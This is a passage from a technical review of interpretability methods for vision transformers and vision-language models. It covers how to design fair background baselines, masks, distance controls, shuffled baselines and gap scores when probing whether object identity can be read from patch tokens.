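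The head may also read patch tokens in the wrong direction. Just before the last layer, a patch token can affect the answer only through attention, which transforms its vector before adding it to the CLS token. If M stands for that transformation and aᵢ for the attention weight, token i contributes approximately

aᵢ w_c·(Mhᵢ)

to the score for category c. (This leaves out normalisation and the small network that follows attention.) Fixed-head decoding leaves out M. If M reverses the relevant direction, a token with a low score for "dog" makes the model more confident that the image shows a dog. A trained probe learns its own direction, so a reversal of this kind doesn't prevent it from reading the category.

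Schaffer and colleagues' proof builds on this freedom. Their toy image is a row of N numbers. One number comes from an object in one of K categories, and the rest are noise unrelated to the category. Each number becomes a token with one entry per category. The entry for category i at position n, eᵢₙ, is proportional to how much more likely that number is under category i than under background noise.

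A single attention step adds α times the sum vᵢ = Σₙ eᵢₙ to every token, where α is a constant in the model's weights. The CLS token starts with zeros in these entries. The head divides each entry by α, takes the logarithm and adds a constant βᵢ, which gives the scores

CLS token: log(vᵢ) + βᵢ

patch token n: log(vᵢ + eᵢₙ/α) + βᵢ

The CLS scores do not contain α, so the model is the same optimal classifier for every permitted value, but the patch scores depend on α. When α is positive, strong evidence for the category raises a token's score, and the object scores higher than the background on average. When α is −1 or less, the same evidence lowers the score, and the background scores higher on average. As α grows very large in either direction, the difference between their average scores disappears.

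In all three cases, the object token still contains its own evidence eᵢₙ, so a low score cannot mean that the token has lost this evidence. The toy model is also an example of broadcast without use. Attention adds the sum to every patch token, so a probe could often read the category from the background, but the answer comes from the CLS token alone.

The proof doesn't explain why CLIP has an inverted map. Schaffer and colleagues trained small 12-layer transformers on synthetic images and found that the data influenced but didn't fully determine which pattern appeared. In one setting, three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced an aligned map, an inverted one and one with no clear preference.

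Similarity to the CLS token can mislead in the same way. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, masking the most similar patches, which lay mostly on background, had little effect on accuracy, while masking the least similar ones reduced it by up to 60%. However, this experiment tests which pixels the model needs, and a later-layer token can matter even if the model does not need the pixels in that token's patch.

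### Matching the evidence to the claim

Researchers still need the background baseline to show that identity is readable specifically at the object. This matters to someone training a segmentation layer on a frozen encoder, who needs to know where a linear layer can read an object's identity, whether or not the encoder's original classifier used it there. To show that the model uses identity at the object, researchers need an intervention as well as the baseline.

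| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High object accuracy | A probe can read identity from the object's tokens | Whether background tokens would do as well |
| Object accuracy well above background accuracy | The probe reads identity more easily on the object | Whether the model uses it there |
| Background accuracy above the object-removed baseline | The object adds information to background tokens | Whether later layers read that information |
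| Higher fixed-head score on the object | Object tokens score higher for that category under the head | Whether a trained probe would find more information there |
| Patching changes the answer | The patched tokens affect the output from that layer | Whether they contain identity or another signal that helps to compute it |
| Patching has no effect | That particular replacement does not change the output | Whether other tokens contain copies |

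Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, used both kinds of test on a different property, the order of three objects in a row. They trained linear probes on object tokens to predict each object's position. The probes also gave consistent answers on background tokens, in strips aligned with the objects. Cui and colleagues then swapped the position information of the left and right objects while keeping their colours in place. Swapping it only in the objects' tokens did not reliably change Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, but swapping it in the tokens of their background strips as well did.

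The background tokens therefore contributed to the answer, which the probes alone could not have shown. In another test, on COCO photographs, Cui and colleagues added the probes' directions to every image token. This corrected 54.5% of a smaller Qwen model's spatial mistakes, while random directions corrected 13.1%. But order is a relation between objects, and the ablation studies suggest that these models rely much more on an object's own tokens to name it.

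A similar experiment could test identity directly. A researcher would paste a cat into one copy of a photograph and a dog into another, with both animals covering the same patches. The background pixels are then identical, so any difference between the two sets of background tokens must come from the pasted animals. The researcher would transplant all the background tokens from the dog image into the cat image at one layer. If D is the model's score for "dog" minus its score for "cat", the effect is

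F = (D_patched − D_cat) / (D_dog − D_cat)

F is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it carries the whole difference across. It must be 0 before the first layer, which provides a check on the procedure. Repeating the patch with the object tokens allows a comparison between the two regions. If a probe trained on the background tokens can tell the animals apart at a layer where F is still close to 0, the object's identity has reached the background, but that copy alone does not change the answer.

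## Which patches make a fair control

The four views disagree partly because researchers sample different patches. Raghu and colleagues probed the top left corner of the image, Khajuria and colleagues drew tokens from the whole grid, and Vilas and colleagues used the tokens outside the object's mask. Darcet and colleagues sorted tokens by norm and used no mask. These choices can give quite different background accuracies for the same model, so a locality gap is hard to interpret without knowing which patches the researchers sampled.

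### Patches on the object's edge

Patches on an object's outline can contain both object and background, so researchers need a rule for handling them. Schaumlöffel and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used an any-pixel rule, which counts a patch as object if the mask touches it anywhere. A majority rule requires the mask to cover more than half of the patch. Other thresholds are possible, and *Token Pruning using a Lightweight Background Aware Vision Transformer* (2024) counts a patch as foreground when objects cover more than 10% of its pixels. Researchers can also discard mixed patches. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trains probes to tell foreground patches from background and leaves mixed patches out of both training and scoring.

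The rule affects a large share of an object's tokens. A square object 32 pixels wide that is not aligned with a 16-pixel grid touches nine patches but fills only one. In Schaumlöffel and colleagues' COCO images, objects took up about 8% of LLaVA's tokens under the any-pixel rule but only 3% without their outermost ring, so more than half of the object tokens were on the edge.

An invented example shows how each rule biases the gap. Suppose an image has 196 patches, with 20 fully on the object, 156 fully on the background and 20 mixed. A probe's accuracy is 80% on the object patches and 40% on the background patches. Among the mixed patches, its accuracy is 75% on the ten that are mostly object and 65% on the ten that are mostly background.

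| Rule | Object accuracy | Background accuracy | Locality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pixel | 75.0% | 40.0% | 35.0 points |
| Majority | 78.3% | 41.5% | 36.8 points |
| Discard mixed patches | 80.0% | 40.0% | 40.0 points |

The any-pixel rule keeps object pixels out of the background but lowers object accuracy by including patches that barely touch the object. The majority rule leaves pieces of the object in the background, which barely changes background accuracy when the background is large but changes it a lot when the control samples only patches close to the object. With ten mixed patches and twenty pure ones, background accuracy would be 48.3% and the gap would shrink to 30 points.

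Discarding mixed patches gives the cleanest comparison and, in this example, the widest gap. But small and thin objects lose most or all of their tokens, so the result describes large, compact objects. A study that discards mixed patches should therefore report how many objects it lost, and can report accuracy on the mixed patches separately.

Edge tokens can carry much of the usable signal. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced an object's inner tokens and left its outer ring intact, the smaller LLaVA still named 55.3% of the targets, almost as many as with nothing replaced. If a strict mask rule counted those edge patches as background, the background would contain enough information to name most of the objects the model could name.

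### A buffer around the object

A buffer is a band of patches around the object that the researcher assigns to neither group. It keeps parts of the object out of the background sample when annotators have drawn the outline too tightly. This is a problem in COCO, where Schaumlöffel and colleagues first had to correct coarse masks and missing objects.

The ablation studies give some idea of how wide the buffer should be. Neo and colleagues found that replacing the first ring of neighbours along with the object had a large effect. Adding a second ring had a much smaller one, raising the share of spoiled descriptions from 72% to 77% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 83% to 90% in LLaVA-Phi. They also blocked attention from image tokens to the final token, from which LLaVA-1.5 produces its answer. The model kept 82% of its performance with the object's tokens blocked, 67% with the first ring also blocked,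 and 68% with the second ring added. A buffer of one patch is therefore a reasonable minimum, and two is safer.

However, a buffer also hides short-range broadcast. If attention copies an object's identity only one or two patches outwards, a two-patch buffer removes the tokens that would show it. A wide buffer suits a study of whether identity reaches distant parts of the image, but a study of how sharply the signal is localised needs the patches in the buffer and should report them separately.

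The same ring width in tokens can also span different numbers of encoder patches in different models. InternVL merges each 2 by 2 block of encoder tokens into one before passing them to the language model, so a one-token ring is two encoder patches wide. On a small grid, a buffer can cover much of the image. A 5 by 5 object with a two-patch buffer covers 81 of the 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid, and most of the remaining patches are near the image border.

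### Accuracy as a function of distance

Instead of choosing a single buffer, a researcher can measure background accuracy at every distance from the object. Let patch i be at row rᵢ and column cᵢ. Its distance from the object is

d(i) = min over object patches j of max(|rᵢ − rⱼ|, |cᵢ − cⱼ|)

A patch that touches the object, even at a corner, has a distance of 1, and the next ring has a distance of 2. Straight-line distance also works, but it gives larger values on the diagonals, so a study should state which it uses. The measurement should start from the nearest object patch, because measuring from the object's centre could make a patch touching a large object count as more distant than one several patches away from a small object.

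The shape of the curve narrows down the possible explanations:

- A flat curve well above chance suggests a signal that is available across the image, either because attention has spread a summary or because the whole scene predicts the object.
- A falling curve suggests that information spreads mainly to nearby patches, or that the useful cues cluster around the object, like the water around a boat.
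- A stepped curve, high for a patch or two and then level, suggests mask errors or a narrow halo of object information on top of a more general signal.

Plotting the object-removed baseline on the same axes helps to separate these explanations. If the baseline falls in the same way, the decline comes from the scene. Looking at single images also helps, because steps at different distances in different images can average into a smooth slope. Direction may matter too. Cui and colleagues found information about the order of objects in background strips aligned with each object, and a curve that pools all directions would mix such strips with the rest of the background.

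Distant patches differ from nearby ones in more than distance, because they lie mostly at the image borders, where high-norm tokens are more common. Large objects also leave few distant patches, or none if they fill the image.

Averaging across images at each distance can produce a decline that exists in no single image. Suppose half the images contain a large object and have a background accuracy of 70% at every distance, but have no patches more than four away from the object. The other half contain a small object and have a background accuracy of 50% at every distance. If both halves count equally up to a distance of four, the combined curve is at 60% over that range and then drops to 50%. The drop occurs because the large-object images no longer contribute, but it looks like a halo around the object.

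Stratified matching corrects for this. The researcher sorts the images into bands k by object size, compares two distances within each band, and averages the differences with fixed weights wₖ:

Δ = Σₖ wₖ [Bₖ(d₁) − Bₖ(d₂)]

Only bands with tokens at both distances can contribute. In the example, only the small objects remain, and the difference for them is zero. The same procedure can match tokens on distance from the image border. A stricter version compares only tokens from the same image. Either way, the result no longer covers objects that fill most of the picture, and researchers should report how many images they dropped.

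### What studies of object binding show about distance

Some of the most detailed data on distance come from studies of probes that predict whether two patches belong to the same object. This differs from predicting category, because a probe could decode "zebra" perfectly from patches on two zebras and still not detect that they are different animals. These studies don't measure background accuracy, but they show how easily distance can be mistaken for information about objects.

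In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on pairs of patch tokens x and y from ADE20K, a set of densely annotated scenes. The probe computes xᵀWy + b, where W is a learned matrix, and converts this score into a probability that the two patches share an object. It reached 90.2% accuracy with DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different".

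Li and colleagues also report a baseline that uses only a threshold on "patch embedding distance", which reached 77.2%. They say it captures dataset statistics, so it is unclear whether they measured distance in the image or between the tokens' vectors. In either case, their probe reached 76.3% with a masked autoencoder, which is 3.7 points above always answering "different" but 0.9 points below the distance baseline.

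In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) used the same kind of probe to test how the result depends on the distance between patches. Singal assigned patches to objects by majority vote and trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. The table shows how likely the probe was to link two patches of the same object in DINOv3-Large, a newer relative of DINOv2. Sizes and distances are in patches.

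| Distance between the two patches | Object size 8–16 | Object size 16–32 | Object size 32–64 | Object size 64 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The four columns are nearly the same at short and medium distances, so object size explains little of the decline. Singal fits the curve with

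P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

where λ is the distance over which the link weakens and c is the level at which it settles. On COCO, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond fifteen patches, with λ at about 5.5 patches and c at about 0.43. CLIP gave similar values (7.6 and 0.42). With a masked autoencoder, the probe was close to chance and there was no curve to fit. The size of the decline also depends on the probe. In DINOv3, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 across three kinds of probe, so these numbers do not describe the encoder alone.

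Singal says that some decline is expected, because neighbouring patches have similar features, and puts more weight on the level c, which seems to reflect category. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at telling two objects apart when they belonged to the same category, and this difference remained after matching for distance and object size. But the curve covers only pairs of patches on the same object. A level of 0.43 is evidence of a long-range link only if the probe links patches on different objects less often at the same distance.

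Singal's study also shows what matching can remove. Partly hidden objects at first seemed 8 to 10 points easier for the probe to bind. They also tended to be larger and more central, and after matching on size the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2. Matching on size doesn't control for shape, though. An object of 16 patches or fewer can only contain two patches more than 15 apart if it is very long and thin or in separate pieces, so the lower rows of the table include some unusual objects.

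*Objects as Addresses* (2026) removes distance as a cue. Each same-object pair comes from one instance, such as one zebra, and each different-object pair comes from two instances of the same category in the same image. The sample contains equal numbers of both kinds of pair at every offset, such as three columns right and one row down. A patch belongs to an instance if the instance covers at least 60% of the patch's usable pixels.

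The study reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-object pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen different-object pair, so chance is 0.5. Before matching, proximity alone reached 0.79 on COCO pairs of the same category. That score would have looked like good evidence of binding, although proximity doesn't use the model's vectors. After matching, it fell to chance. On the matched pairs, similarity between the patch tokens reached only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight Base-size models. Comparisons inside selected attention heads, using queries, keys or attention weights, did better, at 0.62 to 0.81. The study used no trained probe for this test, so a learned comparison might find more in the tokens.

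For a category probe, the equivalent of the proximity score is a classifier given only a token's row, column and distance from the object. If this classifier beats chance, the background sample needs to be matched on position.

### Position, other objects and high-norm tokens

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* measures position bias in its own task with a fixed map of how often each grid position is foreground in the training images. The bias was substantial, probably because photographers centre their subjects, but probes on pretrained models did much better than the map. Position is also a strong cue for grouping patches. In *Objects as Addresses*, clustering patches by row and column alone separated repeated objects slightly better than clustering DINOv2's final patch vectors (0.325 against 0.289, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

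To match on position, the researcher compares object tokens with background tokens at the same grid position in other images. Let Oₚ be the accuracy at position p on images where the object covers p, and Bₚ the accuracy at p on images where it doesn't. The matched gap is Σₚ wₚ(Oₚ − Bₚ), where the weights wₚ sum to one. Both groups also need the same mix of categories at each position. The comparison excludes corners that objects rarely cover.

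The background may contain other objects. If the probe has to detect a dog, a token on a second dog does not belong in the background sample, because its patch shows a dog. Tokens on a chair can stay, but they should be grouped separately from tokens on carpet or wall. Chairs may help predict dogs when walls do not, and Khajuria and colleagues' probes could often identify the main object from tokens on a secondary one. Some objects in COCO have no mask, so a supposedly plain background may still contain a few of them.

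High-norm tokens, which can hold a summary of the whole image, need separate treatment too. Whether to include them depends on the claim:

- To test whether identity is readable only on the object, the control should include them, because they are background tokens from which a probe may read it.
- To test whether identity reaches ordinary background patches, the control should exclude them, since a few can raise the average considerably.

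Reporting background accuracy with and without them answers both questions, and accuracy on the high-norm tokens alone shows where any difference comes from.

The results also depend on how the researcher identifies these tokens. Darcet and colleagues chose a fixed cutoff for DINOv2. Neo and colleagues, and later Schaumlöffel and colleagues, selected tokens with norms more than two standard deviations above the mean. This rule transfers easily to other models, but it can select tokens even when there is no separate group of unusual ones, so it helps to plot a histogram of the norms first. In Neo and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5, the rule selected about three tokens per image, and replacing them spoiled only 5% of descriptions. In Schaumlöffel and colleagues' test, replacing them left object naming about as good as before (59.5% against 58.1%). High-norm tokens may therefore have little effect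 on a language model even if they strongly affect a probe.

An unusual token can stand out by the attention it receives as well as by its norm. *Objects as Addresses* describes an attention head in SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, that sent about a third of each patch's attention to a single patch. The study's formula for predicting where attention lands failed in this head (R² = −0.16) but worked fairly well (R² = 0.60) after the researchers left out the two most-attended patches in each image.

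Filtering out the tokens most similar to the CLS token would be a mistake in a test for broadcast. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, those tokens lay mostly on background, so the filter could remove evidence of broadcast.

### Token order inside a language model

In a vision-language model, background tokens that come before the object's first token can serve as a control that a vision transformer alone does not offer. As *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) explains, the language model treats image tokens like words in a text. It receives them as a sequence, usually in raster order (row by row from the top left), and causal attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. These background tokens therefore cannot receive information from the object's tokens inside the language model.

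If the top row of an object starts at row 10, column 8 of LLaVA-1.5's 24 by 24 grid, then 9 × 24 + 7 = 223 of the 576 image tokens come before the object. If a probe can identify the object from one of these 223 tokens, the information came from the scene or from the vision encoder, where patches can attend to each other in any direction. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) likewise applies the causal condition in its calculations within the language model but not from encoder patches to language tokens.

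Comparing tokens before and after the object is not enough to measure what the language model adds. Earlier tokens lie higher in the image, so they show more sky and less ground, and later tokens can contain scene cues from more of the picture. A better test is to replace the object's tokens with an average token at the language model's input, as in the ablation studies, and probe the background tokens at a later layer. Any drop in accuracy on the later tokens shows that they received information from the object's tokens inside the language model. The earlier tokens must stay exactly the same, so any change in them reveals a bug in the code.

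This control could help explain an observation by Neo and colleagues. They decoded the tokens of a photograph of apples with the language model's output layer, found number words at some background tokens, and suspected that the language model had produced these itself. If a token before the first apple also reveals the count, the count is unlikely to have come from the apples' tokens inside the language model. Neo and colleagues also tested whether the last row of image tokens, which can draw on nearly all the others, acts as a summary. LLaVA-1.5's answers did not get worse when they blocked attention from the rest of the image to that row.

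The control fails if a model removes the causal restriction between image tokens, a change that *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* favours. It also needs care with models like InternVL, which can receive the same object twice, first in a close-up and then in a view of the whole image. A token that comes before the object in the whole-image view may still come after the object in the close-up.

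### Four meanings of "shuffled"

Researchers use the term "shuffled baseline" for several different controls. The table distinguishes four kinds and separately lists control tasks, which are a special way of randomising labels.

| What the researcher shuffles | What this preserves | What this destroys | What this tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded tokens, swapped between images at the same grid position | Position, typical token content and label frequencies | The link between a token and its image's label | Whether position and label frequencies are enough for the probe |
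| Locations, drawn at random within an image | The image and the content of every token | The link between the token and the object's mask | Whether choosing tokens on the object helps |
| Pixel patches, permuted before encoding | The pixels inside each patch | The layout of the image and the normal context of each patch | Whether the encoder needs a coherent picture |
| Labels, shuffled between images | All tokens and label frequencies | The link between images and labels | Whether the evaluation leaks answers |
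| Labels, assigned at random to each type of input (control task) | A fixed label for every type | Any meaning in the labels | How well the probe can memorise types |

Swapping tokens between images removes the object and the scene together, so it cannot show which of them a background probe was using. *Objects as Addresses* used this kind of swap to test whether patches on the same object tend to attend to the same region. In DINOv2, the locations that patches attended to distinguished objects with an AUC of 0.870. With attention maps from a different image, the AUC fell to 0.523, so the result did not come from a fixed spatial pattern in the attention head.

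Drawing random locations within an image is only a weak background control because it compares informed with uninformed sampling, as Khajuria and colleagues' random token did. Permuting the encoded tokens and then probing them one at a time is equivalent, provided the probe receives no separate information about position, because each token keeps the content it had in its original place. This is also why Schaumlöffel and colleagues could shuffle all of LLaVA's image tokens after encoding without hurting its ability to name objects.

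Some studies shuffle only part of each token. Li and colleagues used their probe to isolate the component that indicates which patches belong together, then shuffled it across each image's patches. When they retrained a linear segmentation layer on the altered tokens, the overlap between its predictions and the correct regions fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for categories and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. This tests whether it matters that the component is in its original place, but leaves most of the information about the object intact.

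Permuting the pixel patches before encoding is a much stronger intervention, because the encoder builds every token in a new context. Without position information, a standard vision transformer would compute the same vector for a patch wherever it appeared in the grid, so any change in the tokens comes from how the model uses position. Permuted patches can't replace an object-removed baseline, because the object is still in the image. If the object is a dog, for example, attention can still carry information from its fur to the patches of grass.

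Shuffling labels between images should reduce a probe's accuracy on new images to chance. If accuracy stays above chance, the evaluation is flawed, usually because tokens from the same image are in both the training and test sets, so the probe can identify the image and output the label it learned for it. This control catches such errors, but it doesn't show where in the image the object's identity can be read.

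In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can therefore succeed on new sentences by recognising the word and recalling its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about the representation.

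Short descriptions of this method can make it sound like an ordinary label shuffle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs but doesn't mention that each word always keeps the same label. Without that rule, the probe could not have reached 71.2% on unseen sentences with 45 possible labels.

Later papers criticise the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve it. The table stores the label of every word seen in training and guesses the most common label for the rest. Its accuracy is 1 − ue, where u is the share of test words that never appeared in training and e is the error rate of always guessing the most common label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the representations came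 from a randomly initialised model. The score therefore depends on how easily the probe can identify a word from its representation, as well as on how much the probe can memorise.

Image patches have no natural equivalent of a vocabulary, but a researcher could build one by clustering patches by their raw pixels and giving each cluster a fixed random label. Measuring selectivity separately on object and background tokens would be useful, because accounting for memorisation can change how two sets of vectors compare. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer beat its second on part-of-speech tagging (97.2% against 96.6%), while the second layer was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer's small lead may come from easier access to word identity. Similarly, part of a locality gap could arise because object patches are more distinctive than patches of sky or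 grass, and so easier for a probe to memorise.

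## Training, scoring and reporting the baselines

For the same images and model vectors, the locality gap can differ greatly depending on whether researchers train a new probe on background tokens or reuse the object probe. In the invented ten-way experiment, chance is 10% and object accuracy is 82%. A new probe trained on background tokens reaches 61%, a gap of 21 points. If the object probe reaches 38% on the same background tokens without retraining, the gap is 44 points.

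### Two probes, each tested on both regions

The full design trains one probe on each kind of token and tests both probes on both kinds. The percentages continue the invented case.

| | Tested on object tokens | Tested on background tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on object tokens | 82% | 38% |
| Trained on background tokens | 66% | 61% |

The separately trained background probe (61%) tests whether a linear classifier can predict object identity from background tokens. The transferred object probe (38%) tests whether background tokens encode identity in the same form as object tokens, so that the same weights work on both.

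Neuroscientists use the same design to compare brain activity under different conditions. *Multivariate cross-classification* presents successful transfer as evidence that two patterns of activity are similar. *Testing the generalization of neural representations* explains transfer geometrically. For two equally common categories, such as cat and dog, transfer works well when the difference between the mean cat vector and the mean dog vector points the same way in both conditions.

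A simple model shows how much the angle matters. Suppose that background tokens scatter around their two category means equally in every direction, with standard deviation σ. The best linear probe then has an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), where d′ = |δ|/σ is the signal strength and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe trained on object tokens measures along the object's δ, which lies at an angle θ to the background's, so its signal strength is only d′ cos θ. With d′ = 2, the separately trained probe reaches 84%. Although the background tokens contain the same information at every angle, the transferred probe reaches 69% at 60 degrees and 50%, which is chance, at 90 degrees.

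This model assumes the researcher has centred both groups of tokens. The average grass token differs from the average dog token, and this offset alone can push all of an object probe's predictions towards one category. Subtracting each region's mean, computed on the training images, removes the offset. If centring raised the transferred accuracy from 38% to 55%, the offset would account for 17 of the 23 points lost in transfer.

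Work on language models shows why a failed transfer is hard to interpret without the second probe. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. At the position where a model forms its answer, probes transferred only partially between the two versions. Probes trained and tested on the same version could still decode the information, though in four of six model families they did so less well after post-training on at least one set of texts. The paper concludes that post-training had reorganised the information at that position and, in some models, also degraded it, a distinction that transferred probes alone could not have shown.

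Small changes to the input can also make a probe transfer poorly. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), frozen probes on random networks reached 20.6–28.9% on new text with numbered sentences and 11.1–12.2% on the same text without the numbers. Removing the numbers also shortened the input and moved the tokens, so the drop has several possible causes. A patch of grass differs from a patch of dog in at least as many ways, so a drop in accuracy between them could also have several causes.

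Probes can transfer better in one direction than in the other. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) trained probes to detect emotion in two sets of texts, one full of emotional keywords and one of clinical vignettes without them. In every model, vignette-trained probes transferred better to the keyword texts than keyword-trained probes did to the vignettes. The paper's explanation is that the keyword-trained probes relied partly on words that the vignettes lacked. Similarly, an object probe may rely on fur, which grass tokens do not show, while a background probe can only learn signals that are present without fur.

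Some tokens are easier to classify than others, so probes can be compared fairly only on the same tokens. In the table, the transferred probe scores 23 points lower than the separately trained one on the background (61 − 38) and 16 points lower on the object (82 − 66). If a transferred probe clearly beats the separately trained one, that indicates a problem in training, because the background probe could have learned the same weights.

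Published baselines differ in how they train the probe. Huang and Chang trained a separate probe for each kind of token, while Ghiasi et al. and Vilas et al. transferred a classifier fitted to the CLS token. Accuracy on patch tokens therefore measures different things in the two designs.

### Matching the training

If an image has 20 object patches and 156 background patches, the background probe gets almost eight times as much training data from it as the object probe. Drawing the same number of tokens of each kind from each training image removes this advantage. It also ensures that both probes train on the same images, which matters more because all the tokens in an image share one label. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) got 1.28 million training examples from 5,000 images by using all 256 patches of each. This works well for predicting a patch's position,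 because every image supplies all 256 position labels, but the same tokens would supply only 5,000 independent labels for object identity.

Equal numbers of training images can still be too few. If background accuracy is still rising as the researcher adds images, part of the gap in accuracy comes from a shortage of data. Plotting both accuracies against the number of training images shows whether they have levelled off.

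Equal tuning means searching the same settings for both probes and choosing the best ones separately for each. A linear probe's main setting is usually a penalty on large weights, and a faint background signal may need a different penalty from a strong object signal. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* uses a suitable procedure for a frozen probe. It tries three penalties on a 270/90 split of the training examples, refits the probe on all 360 examples with the best penalty, and only then tests it.

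*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) instead gives each control probe the penalty chosen for the real one. This suits its purpose of testing how well the same probe can do with modified labels. A background baseline has real labels, and using a penalty chosen for a different probe could make it look weaker than it is. Khajuria and colleagues used a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, with the software's default settings for every kind of token. This treats all tokens equally but doesn't show that the settings suited any of them.

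The type of probe can reverse a comparison between models. In Singal's study of binding over distance, the near-to-far drop with a bilinear probe was larger in DINOv2 than in DINOv3 (0.44 against 0.19). With a linear probe the drops were almost equal (0.32 and 0.33), and with a small neural network DINOv3 had the larger drop (0.44 against 0.36). Singal measured the models at different layers, but that difference can't explain why the order changes with the probe.

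The baseline and object probes must also average the same number of tokens. Averaging reduces the noise specific to each token, so an average over 150 background tokens can beat a single object token even if none of the 150 is more informative than the object token. Yamada's shuffled and shuffled-then-unshuffled models differed by 31 points when the probe received one random patch token, but both scored about 70% when it received an average of sixteen. Training and testing should also use the same number of tokens, but Yamada's experiment used different numbers.

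The way the average is computed also matters. In Aniraj and colleagues' part-discovery model, the vector for a part is the sum of its tokens divided by the size of the whole grid, so larger parts tend to get longer vectors. The model then normalises the vectors, which prevents it from using these differences in scale. In a background baseline, dividing by the number of tokens in the region avoids most of this effect of region size.

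All tokens from one image belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. This applies even to the transferred probes, which are tested on a kind of token they were not trained on. The dog and the grass in one photograph share lighting, blur and perhaps a broadcast summary, and an object probe could recognise the photograph from any of these. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, a study of magnetic brain recordings, did not face this risk of overfitting when transferring between its two conditions, because they did not overlap. It still used the same cross-validation throughout, to keep the amounts of training and test data equal.

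Images can also come in groups, such as X-rays of one patient or frames from one video. The X-ray collection that Aniraj and colleagues used has 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, so splitting it by image could put the same patient on both sides of the split. The researcher should split such data by patient or by video.

### Scores for the gap

The simplest score is the raw gap, O − B, where O is again object accuracy and B is background accuracy. When background accuracy is at chance, C, the gap can be at most 1 − C, which is 90 points in a ten-way task but only 50 in a two-way one.

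B/O ratios from different tasks aren't directly comparable because the ratio's floor is C/O rather than zero. That floor is 0.12 in the ten-way case and at least 0.5 in any balanced two-way task. Khajuria and colleagues' M₂ has the same fault.

The chance-corrected gap is

G = (O − B) / (O − C)

G is 0 when background tokens do as well as object tokens and 1 when background tokens are at chance. In the invented case, G = 0.21/0.72 = 0.29, so background tokens give 71% of the above-chance accuracy that object tokens do. For the object and background tokens that Vilas and colleagues compared, G is 0.22, with a raw gap of about 16 points.

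Another option is to compare errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) defines probe error reduction as one minus the ratio of the probe's error to the control error, which comes from training the same probe on randomly permuted targets. Using the background error, 1 − B, as the control error gives 1 − (1 − O)/(1 − B). The table shows all four scores for the ten-way case and two other invented cases.

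| Object, background and chance accuracy | Raw gap | Ratio | Chance-corrected gap | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82%, 61%, 10% | 21 points | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 99%, 97%, 50% | 2 points | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 14%, 12%, 10% | 2 points | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The last two rows have the same raw gap but opposite results on the other scores. G is meaningful only if object accuracy, O, is clearly above chance, because near chance it divides one small, noisy number by another. Error reduction becomes unstable when both probes are nearly perfect. Reporting O, B and C lets readers compute whichever score they prefer.

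If a classifier given only the patch's position and the label frequencies reaches 16% in the ten-way case, 16% is a better value for C than chance, and using it raises G from 0.29 to 0.32. Aniraj and colleagues' part specificity has no explicit floor, and its early-masking value is a better reference than chance.

### Easy labels hide the gap

None of these scores corrects for a ceiling on accuracy. In the two-category model above, if d′ is 1.5 on the object and 1 on the background, the accuracies are 77% and 69%, and G is 0.30. If both signals are four times as strong, the accuracies are 99.9% and 97.7%, and G falls to 0.04. The object signal is still 1.5 times as strong as the background signal, but both accuracies are so close to 100% that the stronger signal adds few correct answers.

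Khajuria and colleagues' results for BLIP contain a possible example. For primary objects that the model's own caption mentioned, a probe scored 1.00 on the CLS token and 0.99 on the averaged object tokens. For primary objects that the caption left out, it scored 0.87 on the CLS token and 0.93 on the object tokens. Secondary objects did not follow this pattern, as the probe scored three points higher on the object tokens in both groups.

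The choice of labels can have the same effect within one model. In Darcet and colleagues' study, high-norm tokens gave higher accuracy than ordinary ones by about two points on ten broad categories and by 62 points on aircraft models. So a researcher who finds both accuracies above about 95% should try finer labels, such as dog breeds, before concluding that there is no gap. The researcher can also score the probe by its log loss, which can keep improving after accuracy has stopped. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the right answer.

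### What object tokens add to background tokens

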